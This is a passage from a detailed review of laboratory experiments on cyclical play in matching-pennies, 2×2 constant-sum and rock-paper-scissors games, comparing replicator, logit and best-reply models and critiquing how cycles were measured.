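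To find out whether play moved in a consistent direction, Xu and Wang gave every round a velocity, equal to half the change from the previous round's state to the next round's. If play goes from (0.25, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.75) and then to (0.75, 0.5), its velocity at the middle state is 0.25 to the right. They then averaged the velocities over all visits to each grid point.

The average arrows circled the centre clockwise, the direction of the best replies. Their length, which represents speed, rose by 0.276 for each unit of distance from the average state. This is an angular speed of about 0.28 radians a round, or one circuit every 23 rounds. In the cross-product units used for the Michigan data, the rotation was roughly 0.035 per round, more than twice the rate in the last Michigan game. If everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, the standard error of that rate over the whole experiment would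 have been about 0.0015.

Xu and Wang also found that the arrows were at right angles to the line from the centre, to within a few degrees. Their definition of velocity makes this result almost inevitable, so it does not show that play followed closed orbits, with no net movement inwards or outwards. A noisy inward spiral would produce the same right angles. A group that is pulled towards the centre tends to move inwards after visiting an outlying state, but it must have moved outwards to get there, and the definition averages the two movements. Over a whole record, the inward and outward components, weighted by distance from the centre, cancel except for a small term for the first and last rounds.

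### Six pairs of games in Bonn

Selten and Chmura ran 54 sessions with 16 students each, 864 in all. Each session contained two separate groups of eight, which gave 108 independent groups. Every group played a single game for 200 rounds.

Games 1 to 6 are constant-sum, and 12 groups played each. Games 7 to 12 are not constant-sum, and six groups played each. Selten and Chmura made each of these from one of the first six games by adding a constant to the row player's payoffs in the second column and to the column player's payoffs in the first row. Game 12, for instance, is game 6 with 2 points added in those places. The added constant changes what a player would like the opponent to do, but it doesn't change how much either player gains by switching, so both games in a pair have the same equilibrium and best replies. In a pilot experiment with a game that was not constant-sum, subjects often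 reported trying to cooperate, so Selten and Chmura assigned most groups to constant-sum games, where the players can't both gain by cooperating.

The table gives the equilibrium of each pair, the average play Selten and Chmura observed, and the cycle frequencies that follow from the linear replicator equations. The adjusted frequencies are for the constant-sum game in each pair.

| Games | Equilibrium (p, q) | Average play, constant-sum game | Average play, other game | Standard replicator, cycles per time unit | Adjusted replicator, cycles per time unit |
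|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | (0.091, 0.909) | (0.079, 0.690) | (0.141, 0.564) | 0.145 | 0.016 |
| 2 and 8 | (0.182, 0.727) | (0.217, 0.527) | (0.250, 0.586) | 0.301 | 0.046 |
| 3 and 9 | (0.273, 0.909) | (0.198, 0.793) | (0.254, 0.827) | 0.224 | 0.032 |
| 4 and 10 | (0.364, 0.818) | (0.286, 0.736) | (0.366, 0.699) | 0.325 | 0.059 |
| 5 and 11 | (0.364, 0.727) | (0.327, 0.664) | (0.331, 0.652) | 0.375 | 0.084 |
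| 6 and 12 | (0.455, 0.636) | (0.445, 0.596) | (0.439, 0.604) | 0.419 | 0.107 |

In their 2010 paper on spirals, Xu and Wang had already drawn arrows showing the net movement of play in all twelve games. Play rotated in every game. They judged by eye that the pattern matched the paths predicted by a best-response model, and the next step was to count the cycles.

### Counting turns with a line

Xu and colleagues, whose study appeared in its final form in 2014, drew a vertical line from the equilibrium down to the bottom edge of the square. They joined successive states with straight segments and scored each crossing of the line −1 if it was clockwise and +1 if it was counterclockwise. In game 6, a group that goes from (0.5, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.5) crosses the line from right to left, so it scores −1. If it later returns by the same route, it scores +1 and the two cancel. The absolute value of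 the sum is the number of net cycles. Dividing it by the 199 steps between 200 rounds gives the observed frequency.

Unlike the cross product, this method counts wide and narrow loops equally if they enclose the equilibrium. This makes it better for measuring frequency, but more sensitive to the choice of centre. Groups of four often jump halfway across the square in one round. In game 6, the straight path from (0, 0.75) to (1, 0.5) passes exactly through the equilibrium. If the equilibrium were slightly higher, the step would count as a counterclockwise crossing, and if it were slightly lower, as no crossing.

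In 200 rounds, groups completed about 10 net cycles in game 6 and about three in game 1. Independent play at the equilibrium of game 6 would produce about 44 crossings over the same number of rounds, and the net count would have a standard deviation of about four. Ten net cycles in a single group would therefore be suggestive, but an average of 10 over twelve groups is more than eight standard errors from zero. An average that small also means that play was far from a steady circuit. If there were close to 44 crossings in total, about 27 were clockwise and 17 counterclockwise.

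The result for game 9 was weak. Only six groups played it, and Selten and Chmura found that average choices varied more between groups in this game than in any other. Its equilibrium is also close to the top edge, where the replicator equations predict slow cycling.

### An apparent error in the equilibrium columns

Xu and colleagues' equilibrium formula correctly gives p = 5/11 and q = 7/11 for game 6, but the equilibrium columns in their payoff table seem to swap these values. If they had also started the counting line from the swapped point, they would have counted turns around (0.636, 0.455) instead of (0.455, 0.636).

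Game 1 makes it very unlikely that the coordinates were interchanged. Selten and Chmura, who put the share of the first row on the horizontal axis, place its equilibrium at (0.091, 0.909), in the upper left corner of the square. With the coordinates interchanged, the line would run down from (0.909, 0.091), in the lower right corner. Play could cross it only by moving to or from a state in which all four row players choose the first row. Row players chose the first row 8 per cent of the time, so if they chose independently, all four would do so about once in 25,000 rounds. The twelve groups together played only 2,400 rounds, too few to produce about three net cycles per group.

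Xu and colleagues might instead have swapped the axes for the data as well. The line would then start from the correct point, but the square would be a mirror image and clockwise play would look counterclockwise. They report clockwise cycles. The arrows that Xu and Wang drew in 2010, with the first row's share on the horizontal axis and no counting line, also turn in the direction of the best replies. The predicted frequencies are unaffected either way, because they depend on the payoffs and stay the same if p and q are swapped.

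The error therefore seems confined to the printed columns. Only a recount could settle this completely, and anyone can do one because Selten and Chmura's replication data (2008) are public.

### Observed and predicted frequencies

Xu and colleagues compared the average observed cycle frequency in each of the twelve games with the frequencies predicted by the two replicator models. Play cycled more often in games with higher predicted frequencies.

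| Model | Slope | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Standard replicator | 0.157 ± 0.026 | −0.018 ± 0.008 |
| Adjusted replicator | 0.519 ± 0.081 | 0.001 ± 0.005 |

They concluded that both models explain the differences between games but neither predicts the frequencies exactly, because both slopes are well below one. In an earlier version of the paper, they called this mismatch a crucial puzzle and contrasted it with an electrical circuit, whose resonant frequency physicists can predict exactly.

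The comparison with a circuit is misleading because the time unit in the standard replicator equation has no fixed length. A slope of 0.157 means that one round equals 0.157 units of model time, so one unit lasts a little over six rounds. The slope therefore estimates how fast people adjust, which the model does not predict.

A slope of one is still an imperfect test of the adjusted model, because the model's predictions depend on what counts as payoff. Dividing by the average payoff removes only the effect of the units in which the experimenter measures payoffs. Each subject received €5 for attending, worth about 1.6 points a round at the Bonn exchange rate. Including this fee would cut the predicted frequency in game 6 from 0.107 to 0.076 and so raise the slope, without any change in behaviour.

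The replicator models predict that observed frequencies will be proportional to the calculated ones, so the regression constant should be zero. The adjusted model passes this test easily, but the standard model nearly fails it (p = 0.056). The standard model's constant of −0.018 equals −3.6 cycles in 200 rounds, which is larger in magnitude than the observed count in game 1.

Xu and colleagues prefer the adjusted model partly for this reason and partly because its slope has a larger t-value (6.4 against about 6.0), but that difference is negligible with twelve data points. The two models' predictions correlate at 0.97 across the constant-sum games, so no regression on these data could separate them well. Games 1 and 6 taken alone slightly favour the standard model. It predicts that game 6 will cycle 2.9 times as often as game 1, while the adjusted model predicts 6.7 times. The observed ratio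 is about 3.3, but one more cycle in game 1 would lower it to 2.5 and one fewer would raise it to 5.

The paired games offer a cleaner comparison in principle. The standard model predicts the same frequency in games 6 and 12. The adjusted model predicts slower cycling in game 12, at 0.088 instead of 0.107, because the extra points raise average payoffs. With a slope of 0.519, that difference amounts to about two cycles in 200 rounds. The standard error from chance alone is also about two cycles, so the experiment was too small to detect the difference.

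Xu and colleagues themselves offer a rival explanation, that the frequency depends on how far the equilibrium lies from the centre of the square. In these games the two explanations make almost the same predictions, because the stakes are equal and the standard prediction depends only on the position of the equilibrium. The frequency it predicts has a correlation of −0.98 with distance from the centre, and both explanations rank the six equilibria in the same order. Logit dynamics predicts much the same ranking.

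An experiment that changed the stakes but kept the equilibrium fixed could distinguish between some of these explanations. Doubling every payoff doubles the frequency under the standard equation. It has no effect under the adjusted equation, and should have none if only the distance from the centre matters. The matching-pennies experiment does not help much, because its payoff differences are nearly the same as those in Bonn, 10 points instead of 11. Its frequency of one circuit in 23 rounds is about 0.11 times what the standard equation predicts, close to the 0.12 for game 6. However, points were worth different amounts of money in the two laboratories, and frequency was measured differently.

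### The size of the loops

The linear replicator equations predict loops of constant size, so Xu and colleagues compared the average radius in rounds 1 to 100 with that in rounds 101 to 200 and found no significant change. The result was the same when they started the counting line at the average state of play in each game, or in each group, instead of at the equilibrium.

In their measure of radius, crossings in opposite directions offset each other. A worked example in the earlier version gives a radius of −0.115, which is possible only with such offsetting. The published values are correspondingly small. Measured from average play in game 6, the radius was 0.075 in the first half and 0.060 in the second. One person changing their choice moves the state by 0.25, so the groups cannot have been travelling round loops of that size. A change in the balance between clockwise and counterclockwise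 crossings would alter the radius even if the paths stayed equally wide.

The test also has limited power. In game 2 the radius rose 70 per cent, from 0.027 to 0.046, but the difference was not significant. Across all twelve games the average rose from 0.050 to 0.054, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 17 per cent to a rise of 34 per cent. Cycling did not die out or grow dramatically in the second hundred rounds. This is consistent with closed orbits, but also with an inward spiral sustained by random choices.

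### Where the centre lies

Averages test for closed orbits more sharply than the radius does, and as in the first Michigan game, they are not what closed orbits would produce. The column players' average was below equilibrium in all twelve Bonn games. In game 1 it was 0.690, while the equilibrium is 0.909. An unfinished circuit at the end of a record might explain a small gap, but it is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.22 in game 1, where the groups completed about three net cycles.

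The payoffs in game 1 suggest how such a gap could last. When row players choose the first row 7.9 per cent of the time, the first column earns a column player only 0.13 points a round more than the second, or about a fifth of a cent, so a column player who chooses the second column too often loses almost nothing. Row players, by contrast, gain 2.4 points a round by choosing the second row against the column players' average, and they chose it 92 per cent of the time.

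Selten and Chmura ran the experiment to find out which theory best predicts average play. They compared Nash equilibrium, the ordinary mixed equilibrium, with four alternatives:

- In quantal response equilibrium, players choose noisy best replies to each other.
- In action-sampling equilibrium, each player recalls a small sample of the other side's choices and plays the best reply to it.
- In payoff-sampling equilibrium, each player recalls a few results from each of their own strategies and picks the one that earned more.
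- In impulse balance equilibrium, a player who could have earned more from the other strategy feels an impulse towards it, with losses counted double, and the impulses in the two directions balance.

Judged by the squared distance between its predictions and each group's choices, impulse balance performed best, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, quantal response and Nash equilibrium. The difference between the first two was too small to separate them.

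Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, reanalysed the data, corrected several computational errors and found that the ranking only partly held. Nash equilibrium still fitted clearly worst, but the four alternatives fitted about equally well. In a reply of the same title, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but thought it an exaggeration to say that the data could not distinguish the alternatives at all. In their new tests, both sampling theories fitted better than quantal response over all the games, and impulse balance fitted at least as well as quantal response.

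Quantal response equilibrium matters most for cycling because logit dynamics turns around it. Selten and Chmura originally estimated the sensitivity to payoffs, λ, at 8.84. At that value, people would play game 1 almost exactly at the ordinary equilibrium, at (0.070, 0.882). According to Selten and colleagues, Brunner, Camerer and Goeree's estimates from several data sets were all 3.62 or lower. At λ = 1 the rest point of game 1 is (0.043, 0.628), much closer to the observed (0.079, 0.690). Quantal response therefore appeared to fail in the original study largely because the estimate of λ was wrong.

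These comparisons use average play, but play may circle a different point. The checks with different counting lines give more direct evidence of which point it circles. If a group's loops tend to enclose its average state but miss the equilibrium, a line drawn from the average will record more turns than one drawn from the equilibrium. In the earlier version of the paper, Xu and colleagues regressed the observed frequencies on the adjusted replicator's predictions for each starting point. The last two columns below show their results converted into fitted numbers of net cycles in 200 rounds.

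| Line starts from | Slope | Constant | Fitted cycles, game 1 | Fitted cycles, game 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.498 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| Average play in the game | 0.411 | 0.012 | 3.6 | 11.0 |
| Average play in the group | 0.391 | 0.015 | 4.3 | 11.4 |

In game 6, average play is close to the equilibrium, so starting the line at one rather than the other makes almost no difference to the fitted count. In game 1, average play is far from the equilibrium, and moving the start of the line from the equilibrium to the group's own average roughly doubles the fitted count. This suggests that play in games like game 1 turns around a point nearer to average play than to the equilibrium. A direct count for game 1 would be better evidence, because the fitted counts summarise all twelve games.

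Xu and colleagues concluded the opposite, writing that the equilibrium performs better because it brings the observed frequencies closest to being proportional to the predicted ones. This supports choosing the equilibrium only if the adjusted replicator model is correct, and that model implies that play should average to the equilibrium over whole circuits of small loops. A misplaced line could also make the frequencies look more proportional than they are, by missing turns in the games where the model predicts few.

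Risk aversion, as well as noisy choice, may move the centre. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, designed a game in which each player has a safe choice and a risky one. At equilibrium, column players should take the risky choice 53 per cent of the time, and the paper proves that noisy best replies could never bring this below 50 per cent if players were indifferent to risk. In six groups of 10 to 12 people, column players took it 35 per cent of the time. Adding risk aversion explained the result, and estimates of risk aversion were similar in several other games. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, also found little support for the shift that quantal response equilibrium predicts when payoffs grow, and got a better fit by letting people differ from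 one another.

The Bonn subjects played for cash, so risk aversion could also have shifted the centre of their cycles. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree found in data from other experiments that adding loss aversion improved the fit of the alternative models that lacked it. Selten and colleagues replied that in the Bonn constant-sum games, adding loss aversion made quantal response fit significantly worse.

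## Rock-paper-scissors and continuous-time experiments, 2006 to 2021

Rotation in the Michigan and Bonn experiments was so weak that researchers had to add up thousands of rounds to establish it. *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) reports groups of eight students whose average choices circled the equilibrium ten or more times in three minutes, clearly enough to see on a graph. The students could change their choices at any moment, and a coloured display showed them what every option was currently earning. Some experimenters who ran similar games in ordinary rounds reported no cycles. Comparing the designs helps explain when cycling becomes visible, although three-strategy games can also behave in ways that 2×2 games cannot.

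### Stable, neutral and unstable equilibria

In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one, so best replies go round in a circle. Suppose a tie pays 0, a loss costs 1 and a win pays w. Choosing each strategy a third of the time is an equilibrium whatever the value of w, but w determines how play moves around it. If x, y and z are the shares of the three strategies in one large population, replicator dynamics makes ln(xyz) change at the rate

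(w − 1)(1 − 3(xy + yz + zx)).

The second factor is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else inside the triangle of possible shares, and xyz is largest at the equilibrium. If a win adds more than a loss takes away, xyz therefore rises and play spirals inwards. If the two are equal, as in the children's game, xyz stays constant and play follows closed loops, as in game 6. If a win adds less than a loss takes away, play spirals out towards the edges. In this unstable version, a tie is almost as good as a win, which draws learners towards the corners of the triangle, where most people make the same choice and ties are common.

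A 2×2 game with circular best replies cannot be unstable in this way. One player's gain from switching is proportional to q − q\*, and the other's is proportional to p − p\* with the opposite sign, so rescaling one player's payoffs makes the game strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game.

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can fail to converge in games with three strategies per player. In game 6, the cycles lengthen more slowly than the number of rounds played, so the running averages converge to the equilibrium. In Shapley's games, the cycles lengthen in proportion to the number of rounds, so the averages keep cycling too. If players give recent rounds more weight, their choices approach a fixed loop called a Shapley polygon. Michel Benaïm, Josef Hofbauer and Ed Hopkins showed in 2009 that average play then converges to the time average of that loop, the TASP, which can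 differ from the equilibrium. Experimenters can therefore use average play in unstable games to test learning models without measuring rotation.

### Fixed pairs in Montreal

Engle-Warnick and Hopkins (2006), in *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, compared a stable game with an unstable one, each at two levels of pay. The stable game is a rescaled constant-sum game, so it belongs to the same family as the 2×2 games in Bonn. The 128 subjects played in fixed pairs for 100 rounds and could scroll through the full history of both players' choices, but saw only their own payoffs.

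Average play was near equilibrium in most treatments. In the unstable game with low pay, subjects chose the three strategies 29, 36 and 35 per cent of the time, compared with equilibrium predictions of 28, 33 and 39. This is weak support for equilibrium, because people who cycled through the best replies would choose each strategy a third of the time. Column players in the stable game provide a sharper test, because their equilibrium frequency for the third strategy was 48 per cent. They chose it 34 per cent of the time with low pay and 35 per cent with high pay.

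To look for cycling, Engle-Warnick and Hopkins measured how much more often a subject chose a strategy when it was the best reply to the opponent's previous choice. The table gives the range of this difference across the three strategies.

| Game and role | Low pay | High pay |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable, both roles | 8 to 15 percentage points | 9 to 12 |
| Stable, row players | 6 to 7 | 13 to 17 |
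| Stable, column players | 11 to 17 | 14 to 20 |

The fastest-rotating pair in the matching-pennies example had an excess of 10 points on both sides. The cycling was about as strong in the stable game as in the unstable one, which learning theory does not predict. The one difference in the expected direction was that the statistical dependence between the two players' choices grew from the first 50 rounds to the last 50 in the unstable game and shrank in the stable one, where it was still present at the end. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins concluded that classical fictitious play, in which every past round counts equally, did not fit, and that a noisy version with a short memory did better.

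### Two experiments on distance from equilibrium

In *Testing the TASP*, Cason and colleagues added a fourth strategy, called Dumb, which is never the best reply to any single choice. In equilibrium, people choose Dumb half the time. In the unstable version of the game, the TASP puts no weight on it, so the frequency of Dumb should show whether learning is diverging. Groups of 12 played in random pairs for 80 rounds, and after each round subjects saw the choices of the whole group as well as their opponent's.

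Subjects chose Dumb 26 per cent of the time in the unstable game with high pay, and between 37 and 42 per cent in the other three treatments. Instability reduced the use of Dumb but came nowhere near eliminating it. One reason is that people responded weakly to payoffs. With noisy best replies, this equilibrium is unstable only if the sensitivity to payoffs, λ, exceeds about 0.17, but the average estimates ranged from 0.01 to 0.07.

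Cason and colleagues later wrote, accurately, that this experiment had reported no evidence of cycles, but the original paper did not test for rotation. It plotted the share of each strategy in blocks of ten rounds and described the shares rising and falling in the direction of the best replies in two of the sessions. Each session had only eight blocks, which is too few to establish a weak tendency to rotate in one direction.

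The same review lists an experiment by Hoffman, Suetens, Nowak and Gneezy among those without evidence of cycles. They used a symmetric game in which a loss paid 0, a tie 1 and a win 1.1, 2 or 4, making the equilibrium unstable, neutral or stable respectively. Each of the 30 sessions had 12 subjects, who all played against one another in each of 100 rounds. The main measure was the number of subjects who would have to switch actions to produce an even split of four, four and four. If subjects played the equilibrium independently, this number would average 1.9, and 95 per cent of session averages would fall between 1.70 and 2.11. Nine of the ten unstable sessions were above that range, while 19 of the 20 neutral and stable sessions were inside it.

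Distance from an even split is a good test of instability but, like an average, cannot detect rotation, so the final analysis also compared successive rounds. In sessions where subjects learned the group's average payoff, more people chose rock after rounds in which many had chosen scissors, and the other two strategies followed the same pattern. This movement toward the best replies occurred in all three games. Where subjects instead learned how many people had chosen each strategy, they seemed to alternate between trying to beat the most common choice, trying to beat the expected reply to it, and copying it. More information about the group can therefore make simple cycling harder to find, because some people start to anticipate it.

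### Continuous time and the heat map

Cason and colleagues designed their next experiment to suit evolutionary models much better. They used three games with the same equilibrium, in which players choose rock and paper a quarter of the time each and scissors half the time. In the stable game, a tie pays 36 points, a win pays 30 or 60 more than a tie, and a loss pays 6 or 12 less. In the two unstable games, a tie pays 60 points, a win pays only 6 or 12 more, and a loss pays 30 or 60 less. The best replies run counterclockwise in one unstable game and clockwise in the other.

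Eleven groups of eight students at Purdue University and the University of California, Santa Cruz, each played 25 periods of three minutes. Subjects earned the payoff of their own mixture against the group's average mixture, so their earnings did not depend on random pairing. They chose by clicking on a triangle whose corners represented the three pure strategies and whose interior represented mixtures of them. A heat map coloured each point by what it would earn against the group's current behaviour, so subjects could see the payoffs of strategies they had not tried without calculating them.

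All treatments used this display, but the timing differed:

- In the slow continuous treatment, a subject's mixture moved steadily towards the clicked point and needed ten seconds to travel from one corner to another.
- In the instant continuous treatment, it jumped there at once.
- In the discrete treatments, everyone moved together every nine seconds, 20 times a period. Subjects could choose mixtures in one version and only pure strategies in the other.

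The slow treatment produced the clearest cycles. In sample periods, play completed about a dozen cycles in the stable game and ten or eleven in the unstable ones. The cycles reversed direction when the order of best replies did. With instant adjustment, the cycles were faster and more jagged.

### The cycle rotation index

To measure consistency of direction, Cason and colleagues counted line crossings, as in the analysis of the Bonn games, and calculated a cycle rotation index:

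(counterclockwise − clockwise) / (counterclockwise + clockwise).

The index runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no preferred direction. In the stable game with instant adjustment, groups averaged 24.1 counterclockwise crossings and 5.8 clockwise ones per period, which gives an index of about 0.61 and one net cycle every ten seconds. The Bonn groups playing game 6 made 10 net cycles, which corresponds to an index of only about 0.23 in absolute value if they crossed their line about as often as independent players would.

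The index removes the effect of speed, unlike the net count used for the Bonn games. A record with one crossing, in the right direction, gets the same perfect score as a record with 20 crossings all in that direction. This makes slow and fast treatments comparable, but the index is erratic in short records with few crossings.

| Timing | Significant rotation in the stable game | In the unstable game |
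|---|---|---|
| Continuous, slow | Yes | Yes |
| Continuous, instant | Yes | Yes |
| Discrete, mixtures allowed | No | Yes |
| Discrete, pure strategies only | No | Yes |

The two failures to detect cycling are only weak evidence against it. If play in the discrete treatments rotated at 0.029 cycles a round, the rate that Chinese experimenters found in rock-paper-scissors with ordinary rounds, each session would show 2.8 net cycles on average over the 95 steps in its five periods. Chance alone would give that count a standard deviation of about 3. Each treatment had six sessions. If the test treated each session as one observation, as the tests of average payoffs did, significance at the 5 per cent level would require all six to rotate in the same direction, which would happen only about 30 per cent of the time.

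In *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013) reported two mathematical mistakes in the algorithm that counted the crossings. After correcting them, they found significant cycles in all the discrete-time treatments. If they are right, play cycles in both discrete and continuous time, but the cycles are stronger and easier to see in continuous time.

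### The size of the loops and the models compared

Cason and colleagues measured amplitude as the average squared distance of the group's mixture from equilibrium. Amplitude was larger in the unstable games than in the stable one under every form of timing. In the continuous treatments, it fell between the first and last of the five periods in 22 of 24 blocks. Even late in the stable blocks, however, it was about 0.01, so play was still about 0.10 from equilibrium.

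These results distinguish between several models that predict the same direction of cycling. In the unstable games, replicator dynamics predicts loops that grow until they reach the edges. If people always move towards the exact best reply, the loops should approach the Shapley triangle, which has an amplitude of 0.187. Observed amplitudes were significantly below that in every treatment. Models with noisy best replies, such as logit dynamics, predict a smaller loop of fixed size and so fit best. They also predict equal cycle frequencies near the equilibrium in the stable and unstable games, and the observed frequencies did not differ significantly.

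The stable game is harder for these models to explain, because all the continuous-time versions considered predict that its cycles will die out. Cason and colleagues suggested that the cycles persist because people move in steps that are too large, so the group overshoots when many subjects move at once. With λ at 0.2, the stable equilibrium attracts play only if the group moves less than about 30 per cent of the way to its noisy best reply in each step, and with λ at 0.5 the limit falls to about 10 per cent. This explanation, which they worked out after seeing the data, accounts well for the larger amplitudes in the discrete treatments, but less well for the slow continuous treatment, where steps were smallest and the stable game still cycled. Delayed reactions, or random choices that keep pushing an inward spiral back out, would produce the same pattern.

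Amplitudes in the pure-strategy treatment also include sampling scatter. Eight people mixing independently at equilibrium would have an average squared distance from it of 0.078, nearly eight times the value late in the stable continuous blocks. This scatter would hide a loop of the size seen in those blocks.

Average play also supported the learning models. In the two unstable games with slow adjustment, equilibrium theory predicts shares of 25 per cent each for rock and paper.

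| Unstable game | Rock, observed | Rock, TASP | Paper, observed | Paper, TASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterclockwise best replies | 22.8% | 24.2% | 28.1% | 31.0% |
| Clockwise best replies | 30.3% | 31.0% | 24.0% | 24.2% |

When the cycle was reversed, the less common of the two became the more common, as the TASP predicts. Subjects also earned more in the unstable games, between 48.8 and 50.7 points, compared with an equilibrium value of 48.

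### Ordinary rounds and random pairs

Xu, Zhou and Wang (2013), in *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, used almost the opposite design. Twelve groups of six students at Zhejiang University played the neutral version of the game for 300 rounds, with 2 points for a win, 1 for a tie and none for a loss. The computer formed new random pairs every round. Subjects saw no heat map and learned only their opponent's choice and their own payoff.

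The 12 groups completed an average of 8.5 net cycles in the direction of the best replies, or 0.029 per round (95 per cent confidence interval 0.009 to 0.048). Nine groups had net rotation in that direction. The totals ranged from −5 to 25, a spread nearly twice as large as chance alone would give, so some groups probably cycled much more strongly than others. The rotation did not fade, averaging 3.3 net cycles in the first 150 rounds and 5.3 in the rest.

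The discrete logit model that Xu and colleagues fitted to the data implies that the rate of 0.029 cycles per round came from a slight bias in a sequence of large random jumps, rather than from groups going round regularly once every 34 rounds. In the model, every player chooses afresh each round, and a strategy worth one point more is chosen about 1.22 times as often. Near the equilibrium, on average only about 12 per cent of the group's displacement in one round carries over to the next, rotated by 90 degrees, and the rest of the next displacement is random. The model's single parameter was chosen to reproduce the measured rate, though the model also matched how often groups visited each possible state. It assumes that players know the state of the whole group, which these subjects did not.

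This experiment shows that people cycle even without continuous time, a heat map or any view of the group. The rotation became significant only after about 1,800 group-rounds, three times the 600 in each discrete treatment of the American experiment.

### Timing, matching and explicit mixing in 2×2 games

Friedman and Zhao varied these conditions in games with two roles and two strategies each, so their results are the most directly relevant to zero-sum play. Zhao (2021) gives a fuller account in *Essays on Bimatrix Games in the Laboratory*. In one of their games, the row player earns 800 points if both players choose their first strategy, 200 if both choose their second and nothing otherwise, while the column player earns 200 if the choices differ. In equilibrium, the row player chooses each strategy half the time and the column player chooses the first strategy 20 per cent of the time.

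The experiment had eight sessions, one for each combination of three conditions: whether subjects played in pairs or against the average choice of the other population, whether they moved together every six seconds or whenever they liked, and whether they chose pure strategies or explicit mixtures. Pairs were random but lasted for each 90-second period, so within a period they resembled fixed pairs.

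Zhao sorted each change in the state by direction. Clockwise changes, which follow the best replies, were the most common in every treatment and made up as much as half of all observations, while counterclockwise changes were rare. In discrete time, both sides often switched at once, which may mean that some players were anticipating their opponents' next move. In continuous time, the state usually did not change from one half-second reading to the next, because people do not change their minds that often.

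Scatter was about 0.31 in discrete time with explicit mixtures and random pairs. Restricting subjects to pure strategies raised it by 0.18, while continuous time lowered it by 0.06. Having subjects play against the population average instead of in random pairs barely changed scatter, but it brought average play closer to equilibrium. In discrete time with explicit mixtures, the distance from equilibrium fell from 0.28 to 0.10, but with pure strategies it fell only from 0.22 to 0.19. These interactions are tentative because each combination had only one session.

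In most treatments with random pairs, an even split predicted average choices better than equilibrium did. Zhao points out that cycling can cause this. If a pair jumps clockwise from corner to corner and spends equal time at each, both players' averages will be one half, wherever the equilibrium is. So an average near one half may come from people who respond strongly to payoffs or from people who ignore them.

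### Did the cycles disappear, or did the measures miss them?

| Experiment | Timing and matching | Information about others | Measure | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engle-Warnick and Hopkins | 100 rounds, fixed pairs | Opponent's full history | Replies to opponent's last choice | Found in both games |
| Cason and colleagues, four strategies | 80 or 160 rounds, random pairs | Opponent's choice and group frequencies | Shares in ten-round blocks | Not tested |
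| Hoffman and co-experimenters | 100 rounds, everyone against everyone | Group frequencies or average payoff | Distance from even split; successive rounds | Found with payoff information |
| Cason and colleagues, three strategies | Continuous or 20 rounds, population average | Heat map | Rotation index | Found except in the stable game with discrete rounds |
| Xu and colleagues | 300 rounds, random pairs | Opponent's choice | Net crossings | Found |
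| Friedman and Zhao | Continuous or discrete, pairs or population average | Opponent's or population's choices | Direction of each change | Found in every treatment |

None of the three reports of no cycles is good evidence that rotation was absent. One experiment did not test for it, another used a distance measure that ignores the order of rounds, and the third had short records with little statistical power. Experiments have found cycles in fixed pairs, random pairs and play against a population average, with displays ranging from a single opponent's choice to a complete map of payoffs.

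It is less certain which condition makes cycles visible. Subjects in the three-strategy experiment had the heat map in both continuous and discrete time, although it updated only once a round in the discrete treatments, so it cannot explain the difference between the two. Nobody ran the slow treatment without the heat map, so it may still have strengthened the cycles. Explicit mixtures help by removing most of the sampling scatter. Slow adjustment keeps successive states close together, so a small directional tendency can build up into a smooth path.

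Loops that grow towards a Shapley polygon do not carry over to zero-sum 2×2 games, which cannot have that kind of instability, so the TASP cannot explain why average play in several Bonn games was far from equilibrium. The persistent cycling in stable games does carry over, since the stable game in Montreal was itself a rescaled constant-sum game. Laboratory play can keep turning around an equilibrium that learning theory classifies as stable, at a distance set by noise, step size and reaction time. Experimenters could measure that distance better in a 2×2 game by letting subjects choose mixtures against a population average than by adding rounds of pure choices in small groups, where scatter is larger than the loops.

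## Explanations of the rotation, 2013 to 2026

Play can rotate only if at least one side's choices depend on what the other side did. Several simple habits would create that dependence. Some of them produce the same choices in a 2×2 game, so much of the best evidence on individual behaviour comes from games with more choices.

### Replying to the last round

The simplest candidate explanation is a noisy best reply, in which each player usually picks whatever would have done best against the opponent's last choice. In game 6, two players who followed this rule without mistakes would go clockwise around the four corners of the square in four rounds.

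Players who follow win-stay, lose-shift repeat a choice that paid well and drop one that paid badly, so they need to know only their own results. In game 6, as in matching pennies, a choice pays well only when it is the best reply, so this rule produces the same circuit. An experimenter cannot tell the two habits apart from a record of choices alone and would have to vary what the players can see.

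The effect on a group is easy to calculate in matching pennies. Let a be the chance that a player repeats a choice after a win, and b the chance after a loss. If p is u above one half and q is v above one half, the expected deviations in the next round are

u′ = (a + b − 1)u + (a − b)v

v′ = (a + b − 1)v − (a − b)u.

The terms in a + b − 1 represent inertia. The terms in a − b turn the state clockwise if players stay more often after a win than after a loss. In Xu and Wang's matching-pennies experiment, the average velocity rose by 0.276 for each unit of distance from the centre. Under this rule, the slope equals a − b, so the subjects would have repeated winning choices about 28 percentage points more often than losing ones.

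The rule also explains how those groups could rotate while their shares spread over the grid as they would if players tossed coins. If a and b are constant, different players' choices within a round are uncorrelated in the long run, so the shares vary exactly as much as they would with coin-tossing.

### Winning, losing and copying in rock-paper-scissors

A third choice separates replying to the opponent from copying the opponent, since a losing player can now shift in two directions.

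| Last round | Best reply to the opponent's last choice | Copying the more successful choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rock beat scissors | Rock | Rock |
| Rock lost to paper | Scissors | Paper |
| Rock tied with rock | Paper | Rock |

Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, measured these responses among 360 students, who played 300 rounds in random pairs within 60 groups of six. A loss paid 0, a tie 1 and a win 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. They excluded one group whose members hardly ever changed their choices, and 48 of the other 59 rotated in the direction of the best replies. The average frequency was between 0.018 and 0.031 cycles a round in every version of the game.

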